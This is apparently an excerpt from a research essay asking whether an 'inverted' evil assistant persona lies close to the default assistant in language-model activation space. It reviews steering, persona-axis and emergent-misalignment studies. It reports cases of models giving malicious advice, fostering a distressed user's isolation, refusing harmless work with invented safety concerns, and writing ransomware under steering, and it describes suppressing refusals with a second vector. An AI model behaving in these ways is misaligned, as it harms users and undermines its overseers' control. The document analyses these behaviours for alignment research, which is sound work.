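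A ranking can be no better than the distance it is based on, and Xu, Xu and Wu (2026), in *PersonaManifold*, found that the usual distances only weakly predict how similarly personas behave. They used about 2,000 personas, most of them short descriptions, such as a conflict-averse paediatrician, and the rest literary characters. They computed each persona's average activation relative to a prompt with no persona, and separately measured how similarly the personas responded to 150 questions on topics such as values, risk and decision-making. They then took one persona, a second that behaved much like it and a third that behaved very differently, and checked whether the second was nearer to the first in activation space. On Llama-3.1-8B, it was nearer 61.5% of the time by cosine and 62.1% by straight-line distance, compared with 50% by chance. Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to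 differences in directions along which activations vary little, reached 64.3%.

Xu and colleagues' own measure adds up short steps between neighbouring personas, so the path stays in regions where the model has characters, while a straight line can pass outside them. An assistant and a villain could be fairly close in a straight line but far apart by any route through other characters. Even this measure picked out the more similar of two personas in only 68.2% of cases, although the dissimilar one was always at least three times as far away in behaviour. Distance in activation space is therefore only modest evidence of whether two characters behave alike.

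Steering offers a measure that is closer to what people care about, namely the smallest push that changes the character. A raw steering coefficient won't do, because activations differ in length between layers and models, and the same push can be negligible in one place and overwhelming in another. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) therefore sets the size of the push as a fraction of the activation's own length:

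h′ = h + α|h|v̂

Here v̂ is the steering direction scaled to length 1. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) measures the same quantity after the intervention, as |h′ − h|/|h|. Relatively small values were often enough to switch a model from one language to another, and larger values more often produced unstable text.

Measuring how close two personas are requires finding the weakest push at which a judge recognises the new character, and published work seems to lack this number. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, scaled pleasant and unpleasant steering vectors to the typical length of each model's activations, but they looked for the strongest push that left the text coherent. In the example, going all the way from the assistant to the villain takes 39% of the assistant's length, but the behaviour might change at 10% or only at 35%. The threshold also depends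 on the vector, because a poorly aimed one needs a larger push. Measuring it would require random vectors of matching length as controls, which Berg and Kaiser included, because random vectors easily reduced sycophancy in Qwen.

### Honest and dishonest prompts share most of their representation

Clark reports that the internal representations of paired honest and dishonest training prompts are about 95% the same just before the answer begins. This figure could easily be mistaken for evidence of closeness between the two personas.

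The cosine similarity between the honest and dishonest prompts needs to be compared with a baseline from unrelated prompts. Suppose, for illustration, that it is 0.95, and that similarities are rescaled so the baseline becomes 0 and a cosine of 1 stays at 1. With a baseline of 0.2, the rescaled similarity is 0.94, so the two prompts are exceptionally alike. With a baseline of 0.79, it drops to 0.76. If the baseline is 0.98, the honest and dishonest prompts are less alike than unrelated prompts are.

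A second baseline would be useful because the two prompts share nearly all their words. Replacing "honest" with "hungry" or "left-handed" would also leave most of the representation unchanged. If those pairs share 95% too, the figure reflects the length of the common text and has little to do with honesty and dishonesty being opposites.

Two activations can also differ substantially even when their cosine similarity is 0.95. If they have equal length, the distance between them is √(2(1 − c)) times that length, where c is the cosine similarity. For c = 0.95, that is about 0.32 times the length, which would be a substantial change if added as a steering vector.

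Clark instead uses the overlap to locate what selects the answer. The model names Paris as the capital of France after the honest prompt and Berlin after the dishonest one, so whatever selects the answer must be in the part of the representation that differs. Clark assumes for simplicity that this part is concentrated at the last token, though some of it could be at earlier positions that the model can still read. The example shows that a modest difference in representation can reverse an answer, but an instruction to talk like a pirate might change the reply as thoroughly with an equally small difference.

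### Antonyms and the best case for closeness

The best argument that opposite characters are close is that they usually have nearly everything in common, as a kind nurse and a cruel nurse do. If a model stored their shared traits only once and marked the difference with a single feature, the two characters would be close.

Antonyms end up close together in word vectors because they fit into the same sentences. For example, the other words in a sentence about an expensive hotel would hardly change if the hotel were inexpensive. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues, 2016) lists the nearest neighbours of some words in GloVe, a widely used set of vectors computed from which words occur near each other. The nearest neighbour of "east" was "west", and the five nearest to "expensive" included "cheaper" and "inexpensive" as well as "pricey" and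 "costly".

*Integrating Distributional Lexical Contrast into Word Embeddings for Antonym-Synonym Distinction* (Nguyen, Schulte im Walde and Vu, 2016) measured how well cosine separates synonyms from antonyms, using 2,100 pairs of adjectives, nouns and verbs. With standard word vectors, a random synonym pair had a higher cosine than a random antonym pair only about 65% of the time, so antonyms were almost as close as synonyms. Training the vectors with lists of known synonyms and antonyms raised this figure to 90% for adjectives, 81% for verbs and 72% for nouns. Mrkšić and colleagues also used such lists to push antonyms apart, aiming for a right angle (a cosine of 0). This improved the match with human similarity ratings without making antonyms point in opposite directions.

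This evidence is limited because words of the same kind cluster together whether or not they are opposites. After "west", the nearest neighbours of "east" are "north", "south", "southeast" and "northeast". The nearest neighbours of "British" are "American" and "Australian", which are not its opposites.

*Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (Diera and Scherp, 2026) tested three more recent language models, Pythia-70M, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, on pairs of synonyms, antonyms, more general and more specific terms, and unrelated words. After the first layer, the cosine similarity between paired words was nearly the same for every relation, except for a slight difference at Llama's final layer. A probe could still recognise antonyms. At its best layer in Llama, it was 98% accurate on antonym pairs it had not seen in training, compared with 74% on synonyms. In GPT-2, its best accuracy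 on antonyms was 73%.

The two measurements used different text, which weakens the contrast. Diera and Scherp computed cosines from bare words, while the probe's input came from sentences that contained both words, such as "The word happy relates to sad". The model could have computed the relation while processing the sentence. Even so, a high cosine can coexist with a distinction that the model represents well.

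Diera and Scherp also found that the probe relied heavily on a small part of the activations. They split the activations with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to describe an activation as a sum of a few features out of many thousands, none with a negative value. Removing 256 features, under 1% of the total, stopped the probe from recognising 62% of the antonym pairs. This fits the idea that opposites differ in only a few features, but indicating that two words are opposites is different from marking one as hot and the other as cold. They tested only the probe's decisions, so removing the features might not have changed the model's own output.

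### From words to characters

Part of the analogy carries over. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) used sparse autoencoder features to compare the default assistant in Gemma-3-4B with role-played personas and with characters in stories the model wrote. The four personas were a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog. At a middle layer, after filtering out features that were rare or equally active everywhere, the assistant shared 44 features with the role-played personas and seven with the stories. A chat model apparently keeps using many of its assistant features when it plays a role.

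An inverted assistant produced by role-play would probably also keep that machinery and therefore look close to the default. But so did the dog, or at least the four personas as a group, and none of the four was anyone's opposite. A villain in a story might be much farther from the default than the same villain in a role-play. Comparing a role-played villain with a pirate from a story would therefore make the villain look close for reasons unrelated to its being a villain.

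Inverting a character completely is also a bigger change than going from hot to cold, as it was for the Luigi with four scores. Suppose the assistant has n independent defining traits, each a distance t from neutral. Reversing all of them moves it 2t√n. With nine traits that is 6t, while a character that is neutral on all nine is 3t away. The inversion would be closer only if the neutral character also differed from the assistant by more than √(36 − 9)t, or about 5.2t, in other respects, such as style or setting. Real traits are correlated, which would change these numbers, but the antonym analogy suits a character with one reversed trait much better than a full Waluigi.

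A character often has several possible opposites. *thoughts on the waluigi effect*, a LessWrong post, gives the example of a chatbot that plays a Christian preacher. Its opposite could be a Satanist preacher, an atheist, a nihilist or a scientist, depending on which traits change. The Satanist still preaches, so it might be quite close to the original, while the scientist has much less in common with it. There is no single distance between a character and its opposite until someone specifies which traits to reverse.

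Training provides some evidence about closeness that does not depend on geometry. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned models on stories in which two types of character, such as helpful and dismissive ones, reacted differently to the same trigger. The assistant picked up behaviour most strongly from characters that resembled it, such as helpful and polite ones. When a system prompt made it sarcastic, sarcastic characters influenced it more. If influence in training is a kind of closeness, the dismissive character is farther from the assistant than the helpful one, as most people would expect. This does not show whether a dismissive character is any farther away than a pirate.

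### Ranking an inverted assistant

No published study seems to compare how far an inverted assistant is from the default assistant with how far other personas are. *The Assistant Axis* comes closest. It maps 275 roles, but these are general types such as poet, zealot and pirate. A zealot differs from the assistant in many ways, but it isn't the assistant with its defining traits reversed.

The experiment would be fairly easy to run. Researchers would first list the traits a chat model shows without prompting. They would then write several inverted assistants that reverse those traits but keep the language, format and identity as an AI, and others that reverse only one trait. For comparison, they would need a few hundred other personas, including AI characters that differ from the default in unrelated ways, such as being bored or talking like a pirate. Every persona would answer the same questions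 in the same chat format.

A judge would have to confirm that the model played each part. A model told to be malicious may refuse politely, and averaging those refusals would put the "villain" very close to the assistant. *The Assistant Axis* excluded responses that did not express the role. This is the right precaution, but it leaves fewer examples of the characters the model most often refuses to play.

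The researchers would report where the inverted assistants rank by straight-line distance, by distance scaled to the variation between answers, and by the weakest steering that produces each character. The rankings should be similar across several layers and different sets of questions. The claim of closeness would be supported if the full inversions were among the closest few percent by most measures, and closer than other characters with equally large changes in behaviour. A rank near the middle would suggest that they are just some of the many characters a chat model can play. To test Nardo's claim, the researchers would repeat the procedure on the model from before its assistant training and check whether the inverted assistants rank closer after that training.

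## What lies opposite the default assistant

Several groups have steered a model away from its default assistant and looked at which character appeared. In most of these experiments, the model produced theatrical or whimsical text, and making it malicious took a separate intervention. If an evil character were at the opposite end of an axis from the assistant, steering away from the assistant should have been enough to produce malice.

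### The far end of the Assistant Axis

*The Assistant Axis* maps the characters of three chat models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The models answered 240 questions under five system prompts for each of 275 roles, and averaging the activations over a role's answers gave its vector. The researchers subtracted the average of all the role vectors and applied PCA to find the directions along which the roles vary most. Between 4 and 19 components, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variance.

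The first component was nearly the same in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. Evaluators, reviewers, analysts and consultants were at one end, and bards, ghosts, hermits, wanderers and tricksters at the other. On a scale where the two most extreme roles are at 0 and 1, the default assistant was 0.03 from the professional end. On the next nine components, it was between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearest end, where 0.50 is the middle.

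Reflecting the assistant through the average role reverses its position on every component. The assistant moves from one end of the first component to the other, but it moves less on the rest, where it was closer to the middle. This suggests that its mirror image would be something like a ghost or a bard with few other extreme qualities.

Qwen's third component comes closest to a line from good to evil. It runs from caregivers and healers to spies, saboteurs and smugglers, and the assistant is not at either end. This result depends on the list of roles, because PCA can only find lines along which the chosen roles differ. A list with a hundred villains might have given a first component that ran from kind to cruel.

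Some of the study's other measurements look more like an inversion of the assistant. The traits most similar to Llama's default assistant included patient, diplomatic and generous, and the least similar included petty, sarcastic and flippant. In both Gemma and Llama, the fool, the zealot and the narcissist were among the roles least similar to the assistant. When the researchers repeated the analysis with 240 traits instead of roles, the first component ran from conscientious, methodical and calm to flippant, mercurial and bitter. A petty, narcissistic character is closer to an inverted assistant than a ghost is, though it is more irritating than malevolent.

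The Assistant Axis is the default assistant's average activation minus the mean of the role vectors. Its cosine similarity with the first component was above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model. Subtracting the full axis vector from the assistant's average activation gives the average of a few hundred roles, including both angels and demons, so the way the researchers built the axis gave little reason to expect a villain there.

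The choice of opposite also affects the direction. The assistant vector in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* used only five contrasting roles and had a cosine of 0.83 with the published axis (an angle of about 34°). When both kinds of vector came from the same language, they were less similar, with an average cosine of 0.77 for languages with plenty of training text and 0.60 for those with little.

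### Steering away from the assistant

*The Assistant Axis* tested each model on 50 roles close to the assistant, such as lawyer and debugger, using questions like "Who are you?" Unsteered models usually took the role but still described themselves as AI. With some steering away from the assistant, they described themselves as the character instead. Qwen, in the role of an economist, said it was from São Paulo. Llama invented human and nonhuman identities about equally often, while Gemma invented nonhuman ones more often.

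With stronger steering, Llama and Gemma switched to mystical, poetic prose, whatever role they had. Qwen often kept inventing a human life, though as a debugger it also talked about praying to a god of code. So steering the three models along the same kind of axis didn't produce the same character in all of them, and none typically became an assistant with reversed values.

Steering away from the assistant also made the models slightly more likely to comply with harmful requests, but the prompts in this test had already assigned a harmful role, such as an extremist who promotes violence. Even without steering, these prompts produced harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, compared with at most 4.5% for the same questions without a role, so there was limited room for an increase. The result fits the idea that a model far from the assistant accepts whatever role it is given. It does not show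 that the model becomes harmful when nobody assigns a harmful role.

A second experiment separated the role from the harmful request. The model first answered an innocent question while playing one of the 275 roles, then received one of 440 harmful questions. The further the first answer was from the assistant end, the more often the model then gave harmful answers. The correlations were 0.39 to 0.52, so distance accounts for only 15% to 27% of the variance. The role itself likely accounts for some of the rest. The angel and the demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave harmful answers more often. Answers near the assistant end rarely led to harm, so moving away from that end seems to make harm possible, but not likely for every character.

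The researchers also tested whether keeping a model near the assistant prevents harm. Their method, activation capping, changes an activation h only if its component along the axis v falls below a threshold τ:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here ⟨h, v⟩ is the amount of v in h. If this amount is below τ, the formula raises it to τ; otherwise the minimum is zero and h doesn't change. Capping several layers at once cut harmful answers to the role-based prompts by nearly 60% without reducing performance on tests of general ability. About 40% of the harmful answers remained, so moving away from the assistant along this axis can't fully explain harmful behaviour.

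Models can also drift along the axis during a long conversation, and the characters that appear can be harmful without being the assistant's opposite. In one simulated conversation, Qwen moved towards the far end while a distressed user cut off contact with other people. It promised to be with the user forever and did not encourage them to see anyone else. This was harmful, but it was the assistant's warmth taken to excess, whereas a character with the assistant's traits reversed would presumably have been cold or cruel to the user.

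Danilov and colleagues found something similar in individual features. Certain sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-3-4B separate the detached assistant from a state they call Immersive Simulation Mode, in which the model is absorbed in a role or a story. When a user expressed strong emotion, the default assistant sometimes entered this state and became bizarre and theatrical. Gemma did so immediately, while Llama-3.1-8B drifted into it over several turns. Danilov and colleagues consider this state a counterpart of drift along the Assistant Axis. If they are right, the axis largely reflects how immersed the model is in a character, and that character can be good or bad.

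The axis also seems to predate assistant training. When the researchers ran the chat model's role-played answers through the base version of Gemma 2 27B, they got nearly the same principal components. The base model was reading text that a chat model had written, so this shows only that it already distinguished the characters along similar lines. In a second test, the researchers steered two base models towards the assistant end as the models wrote their own text. When completing sentences such as "My job is to", the steered models described more therapists and consultants and fewer religious callings. Assistant training therefore seems to have placed the assistant at one end of an existing axis, opposite the bards and prophets already at the other end.

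### Adding a villain and removing the assistant

Researchers can compare the assistant with the bad character that appears in emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 wrong answers from a single field, such as health, law or car maintenance. The models then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. One trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank as a quick way to make money.

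To see what had changed inside the models, they used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, or latents, of which at most 64 are active at any token. They ranked the latents by how much their activation rose after fine-tuning, steered with the top 1,000, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. The strongest, which they call the toxic persona latent, is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment.

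OpenAI's December 2025 blog post *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* covers the latents at the other end of the ranking, whose activation fell most. Several of them represent explanations, advice or answers to questions. The one that fell most is the most active latent at the marker that opens the assistant's message. Adding it reduced the rates of misaligned and incoherent answers to below 1% each in every misaligned model.

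Together, the two studies cover four experiments:

| Latent | Operation | Starting model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned persona | Add | Original GPT-4o | Becomes misaligned |
| Misaligned persona | Subtract | Misaligned model | Misalignment falls |
| Helpful assistant | Add | Misaligned model | Misalignment falls |
| Helpful assistant | Subtract | Original GPT-4o | Little misalignment for many of the strongest latents |

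Misaligned-persona latents are often said to work in both directions, meaning that researchers add them to a good model and subtract them from a bad one. Neither operation tests whether the good character has an opposite. The fourth experiment is the relevant one for the Waluigi effect because it subtracts the strongest helpful-assistant latent from the default assistant. GPT-5 described the resulting answers as "creative, abstract, and whimsical", and those produced by adding the latent as "clear, neutral, practical advice". These descriptions are much closer to the two ends of the Assistant Axis than to good and evil.

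The contrast between the two kinds of latent may be partly due to selection. Wang and colleagues looked for latents that cause misalignment when added and reduce it when subtracted, while OpenAI ranked the helpful latents by how well they restored good behaviour. The second study fixed the steering strength at 0.4 times the typical length of the activations, so stronger steering might have had more effect. The result holds for many, but not all, of the best helpful latents.

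Still, the asymmetry has a simple explanation. GPT-4o behaves well by default, so removing the cause of bad behaviour is enough to restore good behaviour. Bad behaviour needs a bad character, and removing the assistant doesn't specify one. OpenAI similarly describes the misaligned latents as actively causing misalignment and the helpful ones as protecting against it.

Some of the latents that restored good behaviour have little to do with being helpful. One represents sad news and deep remorse, another quotations in official announcements, and a third legal and financial documents. They share a serious tone. Since several of the misaligned latents represent sarcasm and satire, the serious ones may work by making the model sincere again. If so, the assistant and its misaligned version differ partly in tone, which is only loosely related to goodness.

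### Why opposites get separate latents

The existence of separate latents for the helpful assistant and the misaligned personas might seem to show that they are not two ends of one axis. But most sparse autoencoders would give them separate latents in either case. They approximate an activation h as

h ≈ b + Σ zᵢdᵢ, with every zᵢ ≥ 0

where b is a fixed starting point, dᵢ is the direction of latent i and zᵢ is how active it is. Suppose that kindness and cruelty really were two ends of one line, with a kind answer at +2 and a cruel one at −3. A single latent could represent both if z could be negative. Since it can't, the autoencoder needs one latent pointing towards kindness, with activity 2 for the first answer, and another pointing the opposite way, with activity 3 for the second. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, show that this applies to the common designs, including the TopK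 type in OpenAI's study. An autoencoder may also drop one end of the line altogether.

Separate latents are weak evidence against a single axis. Steering results are better evidence, because the autoencoder only supplies the direction, while steering acts on the model itself. If a helpful latent and a malicious latent pointed in exactly opposite directions, subtracting the first would be the same as adding an equal amount of the second, and should have made GPT-4o malicious. Subtracting many of the strongest helpful latents did not, which suggests that no strong malicious latent lies directly opposite them.

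The autoencoder could still be responsible indirectly. It learns each latent's direction only from text where the latent is active, so a latent for helpful advice fits the helpful end and may miss the opposite end. The cosine similarities between the helpful and misaligned latents would help test this, although two latents could be far from opposite and still contain opposite components of some broader trait.

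Another way to test for two-ended features is to let an autoencoder's latents be negative. Zhu and colleagues built one that keeps the latents with the largest absolute values, positive or negative. One latent, for example, was positive for "man" and negative for "woman". Across four small language models, the autoencoder generally reconstructed activations more accurately than the usual types of autoencoder, as expected if many concepts have two ends.

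*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports less favourable results. Allowing negative values reduced reconstruction error by around 30% to 40% on some synthetic data but increased it on activations from real language and vision models. The difference may come from how the two groups trained their autoencoders. It is still unclear how many features inside language models have two ends. Neither study tested whole personas.

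### One misaligned character or several

The strongest evidence for a single bad character is that different kinds of bad training seem to produce the same direction. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, fine-tuned models on insecure code, bad medical advice or encouragement to take part in extreme sports. They subtracted a model's average activation on aligned answers from its average on misaligned ones. Adding this vector to a 14-billion-parameter model made it misaligned, and ablating it realigned misaligned models, including ones fine-tuned on different data. Vectors from different fine-tuned models had cosine similarities above 0.8, or angles of less than 37°.

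This agreement is probably not a side effect of fine-tuning in general. Both averages come from the same fine-tuned model, so any drift that affects all of its answers cancels out. Some of the similarity may come from how the researchers identified misaligned answers, since judging every model by the same signs of evil will tend to select similar text. But that would not explain why one vector could realign several models.

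The character also seems fairly recognisable. Soligo and colleagues describe it as stereotypically evil, with extreme sexism, claims of AI superiority and advice that causes physical harm. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, likewise interpret emergent misalignment as a push into a broadly coherent evil persona. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior* also finds that fine-tuning on different narrow tasks changed models' weights in similar directions, and that models with weights between those of two fine-tuned models were still harmful.

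Steering along a common misalignment direction can move a model from the assistant to one villain and back, but this does not show that the villain is the assistant's opposite. Showing that would require the three-point test, with a neutral character as the third point.

The direction may also be unstable. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports only limited evidence for stable internal signatures of emergent misalignment. In its experiments, a few good examples appeared to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but most of this effect came from differences in training response length. After the researchers evened out the lengths, the models again went through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. A vector taken from such models could partly encode length.

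Wang and colleagues found several kinds of misaligned behaviour. Models trained on insecure code tended to mention control or violations of privacy, while those trained on bad advice tended to give harmful advice. Training on obviously wrong answers activated latents for satire and fictional sarcasm, and the resulting models gave more absurd answers. Training on subtly wrong answers activated a latent for understatement. Adding the toxic persona latent led to more illegal suggestions but did not increase factual errors, whereas adding a latent for satire did cause factual errors.

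These results are compatible with a shared direction. The ten misaligned latents were more similar to one another than random latents are, but they were not the same. Two vectors with a cosine of 0.8 can each have 36% of their squared length in directions they do not share (1 − 0.8² = 0.36), so similar vectors can still correspond to different characters. A single vector may be enough to misalign or realign models, even if those models are misaligned in different ways.

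*Geometric Structure of Emergent Misalignment*, a draft paper posted on LessWrong, makes the stronger claim that there are independent kinds of misalignment. It compares vectors from six fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and finds three clusters. The vectors from two models that different groups had trained on bad medical advice had a cosine of 0.85, and those from the finance and sports models had one of 0.75. The vectors from the models trained on profanity and on malicious answers formed a looser pair, with a cosine of 0.41. Every cosine between the medical pair and this last pair was negative, and the angle between the two cluster averages was 100°.

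The angles are hard to compare with those of Soligo and colleagues. The draft's vectors come from the difference between neutral and harmful prompts, not between aligned and misaligned answers, and each model's vector comes from whichever layer steered it best. If these layers differed, cosines between the vectors would mean little, because directions can change from layer to layer. The steering results also fit poorly with complete independence. Vectors from the profanity and malicious models were 57% to 64% effective on models from another group, while that group's vectors were only 12% to 15% effective on the profanity and malicious models.

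The model trained on profanity was verbally aggressive but still mostly helpful, and when it did go wrong it tended to be selfish. The model trained on malicious answers was openly evil. A model trained on subtly wrong medical advice could remain polite but become unreliable. That model and the profanity model would each be the assistant's opposite in one respect, reliability for one and politeness for the other, but they wouldn't be much like each other.

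## Whether a steering direction shows what prompts and training can reach

Steering a model into a character shows that the network can produce that character, but not that a prompt or further training could bring it out. A model's activations normally depend on the text so far, x, and on its weights, θ, so h = f(x; θ). Prompting changes x and training changes θ. Steering changes neither and instead replaces h with h + αv, and there may be no text for which f(x; θ) comes close to that point.

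If subtracting a goodness vector made an assistant cruel, we would know that the model's later layers turn the altered activations into cruel text, but not whether its earlier layers ever produce such activations without steering. A failure to make the model cruel would be just as hard to interpret, since a prompt might succeed where one vector fails.

### One preference vector for several characters

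The best evidence on prompted opposites comes from Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They offered Gemma-3-27B pairs of tasks, such as a maths problem and a short story, and recorded which one it chose. From these choices they estimated a score for how strongly the default assistant preferred each of 6,000 tasks. They then fitted a linear probe, μ̂ = w·h + b, which predicts this score from the activations h at the end of the user's message. They call the weights w the preference vector. On new tasks, the predicted and measured scores correlated at 0.87.

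The probe also worked on six prompted personas it had not been fitted to, including a slacker, a mathematician and a sadist called Damien Kross. The sadist's preferences correlated at −0.15 with the assistant's but at +0.24 with the probe's predictions. The predictions therefore reflected something about the active character's preferences, not just the assistant's.

A second test used 500 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless one on the same topic and followed by a prewritten answer that complied. For the default assistant, the probe scored the harmful versions 4.52 lower than the harmless ones. With the evil prompt, it scored them 1.15 higher. For a separate text-encoding model, given the same conversations and fitted to the same scores, the difference went from −3.23 to −1.01 but stayed negative, so the wording of the prompt probably doesn't explain the reversal.

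This is strong evidence that an inverted character reuses the assistant's mechanisms. But the evil prompt changed the activations so that harmful tasks ended up on the preferred side of the same vector w. That is quite different from reversing w, and changing the activations this way took a full paragraph describing the sadist's tastes.

The swap was also partial. The reversed gap was only about a quarter the size of the original, and the gap changed sign cleanly only in Gemma at the end of the answer. At the end of the user's message, and in the larger Qwen-3.5-122B, the gap shrank towards zero without crossing it.

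Personas that aren't opposites also share machinery. Gilg and colleagues fitted a probe to each of seven personas, including the assistant, and tested each probe on the other six. In all 42 combinations, the probe did better than assuming the two personas liked the same things. If sharing a preference vector made a character easy to reach, the slacker and the mathematician would be easy to reach as well.

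The sadist's preferences are also far from the opposite of the assistant's. The correlation between them is −0.15, which is close to no relationship, while a complete inversion would give −1. The prompt describes someone with no redeeming qualities who finds constructive tasks disgusting, and it would be hard to write a more thorough inversion. Even so, the assistant's preferences are mostly of little help in predicting the sadist's.

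### What the preference vector does when steered

Gilg and colleagues steered the model's choices between two tasks by adding the preference vector to the tokens of one task and subtracting it from the tokens of the other. Across the range of strengths they tested, the probability of choosing the first task went from about 1% to about 99% for the default assistant, and from about 5% to 95% on average for the prompted personas.

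They then steered the model while it answered open-ended questions, and a judge rated how evil the answers were. With the evil prompt in place, adding the vector raised the rating from 3.14 to 4.9. Without the prompt, the rating stayed at about 1, the bottom of the scale, whether they added or subtracted the vector and at every strength. The default assistant changed in other ways. When they subtracted the vector, it refused harmless requests and invented safety concerns to justify this. When they added it, the assistant asserted its own preferences and turned down some work as beneath it.

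The assistant and the sadist share the preference vector, and steering with it strongly affects both, but it doesn't turn one into the other. So a direction's strong effect on two characters isn't enough to infer that it can turn one into the other. The result doesn't rule out that some other vector could turn the assistant evil. The preference vector represents what the active character favours, so there was little reason to expect malice at either end.

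Steering did make the assistant less safe. Adding the vector at high strength raised its compliance with a set of harmful requests from 0% to 65%, and some of the answers contained working ransomware. An assistant that will write ransomware on request is dangerous, but it isn't a character that wants to hurt people. Someone who measured only compliance might have mistaken this for an evil persona.

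In one example, Gemma needed both the evil prompt and the vector to play a sadist. When it had only the prompt and was asked what makes life meaningful, it declined the role and described itself as a harmless AI assistant. With the vector added, it answered as the sadist. The prompt had specified the character, and steering apparently removed the refusal.

In the same study, the probe predicted preferences even better in Qwen-3.5-122B than in Gemma, but steering changed Qwen's choices by only 0.06, compared with 0.94 in Gemma on the same scale. When Gilg and colleagues deleted the preference vector from Gemma's activations, 98% to 99% of its choices stayed the same, more than when they deleted a random direction. Gemma evidently has other ways to represent what it prefers. A prompt could work through any of them, so the effect of steering with one vector is a poor guide to the effect of a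 prompt.

### Vectors that depend on the character

Researchers usually compute trait vectors while the model is acting as its default assistant. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* recomputes these vectors under prompted personas and finds that the vector for a trait such as assertiveness changes with the persona. These changes accompany differences in how well the vectors steer the model and how well probes detect the trait.

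This matters for subtraction because it is meant to move the model away from the assistant, and the further the model moves, the less reason there is to trust a vector measured on the assistant. If a large subtraction produces nonsense, the vector may have stopped representing the trait. A prompt could still bring out the inverted persona, since the model would then compute its activations from a context that includes that character.

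Which characters are dangerous can also depend on whether a model is prompted or steered. *Persona Non Grata* used both methods to give models matched personality profiles and ranked the profiles by how often they led to unsafe answers. The rankings under prompting were similar across models, but they didn't predict the rankings under steering. In one Llama model, a conscientious and agreeable profile was among the safest when prompted and the least safe when steered. If both methods led to the same character, the two rankings should be at least roughly similar.

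### Why a bad character looks cheap to reach

People who think the bad character is close by usually cite emergent misalignment as their evidence from training. If a short round of fine-tuning is enough to turn a carefully trained assistant malicious, it is natural to suppose that the malicious character was already nearby.

A comparison between narrow and general misalignment makes this more persuasive. A model trained on bad medical advice could learn to give bad advice only about medicine, or it could become bad in general. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo and colleagues found the general outcome much easier to reach, by measures of efficiency and stability. Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrower outcome by fine-tuning a Qwen model on risky financial advice and varying how the learning rate changed during training. They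 found no run that learned the advice equally well while behaving clearly better elsewhere. They varied little else in this experiment, so a narrower solution may well exist.

A single example can be enough to find a vector for bad behaviour. The LessWrong post *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too* describes optimising a steering vector until Qwen-2.5-Coder-14B was likely to insert one piece of harmful code into a web server. The same vector made some of its answers to unrelated questions malicious. For instance, the model talked about surveillance and suppression when asked what it would do as ruler of the world. Vectors for four kinds of harmful code had cosine similarities of only 0.22 to 0.37, so several rather different vectors have this effect.

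A vector that an optimiser finds need not match a state that any text produces. Most of the steered answers were not misaligned, and stronger steering led the model to talk more about hacking than about general wickedness. The harmful-code vectors often made the model refuse when used alone, so the experimenter had to add a second vector to suppress refusal. Assistant training seems to have made harmful behaviour harder to reach here, whereas the Waluigi effect predicts that it would make it easier.

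### How cheap it really is

How easily training produces emergent misalignment varies a good deal between models. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently across repeated runs in only 2 of 12 open models. Larger models were more susceptible. The misalignment appeared late, after the model had nearly finished learning the narrow task, so stopping training earlier often avoided it.

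How hard a character is to reach also depends on how researchers measure misalignment. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out that the usual misalignment rates depend on a small set of questions, the choice of judge and the thresholds. They tracked eight kinds of bad behaviour in eight open models and found that models with similar overall rates could behave badly in very different ways, so similar rates don't show that two models have reached the same character.

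Fine-tuning may not produce a character at all. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the bad behaviour simply spreads from the training data to similar prompts. They measured how far each test prompt was from the fine-tuning data in the original model's activations. The fine-tuned models tended to give less evil answers to prompts that were further away, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. Rewriting the same training content in another format, such as code instead of advice, reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average.

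For comparison, Li and colleagues told four models to be evil in the system prompt. The average correlation with distance was then only −0.08, compared with −0.75 for versions of the same models fine-tuned on insecure code. The researchers take this as evidence against a switch to a general evil persona. It is good evidence against a complete switch, but results varied between models. In the Olmo model, the correlation under the evil prompt was −0.66, about the same as after fine-tuning. A fine-tuned model might also adopt an evil persona more often when a question resembles its training data, which would produce the same pattern.

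In the same experiment, the instruction to be evil produced an average evilness score of 50 out of 100 on these prompts, and fine-tuning produced 28. So in these chat models, prompting takes less effort than fine-tuning and is more effective at producing an evil character, at least on average. This doesn't show that the models' assistant training made the prompt work.

### Whether training for good made it cheaper

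These experiments all start from finished models, but the Waluigi effect is a claim about what earlier training changed. General misalignment may have been easier to learn than narrow misalignment even before anyone trained the model to be good. Zhang and colleagues mention earlier work in which emergent misalignment also seemed to arise in a pre-trained model, which suggests that it doesn't require assistant training.

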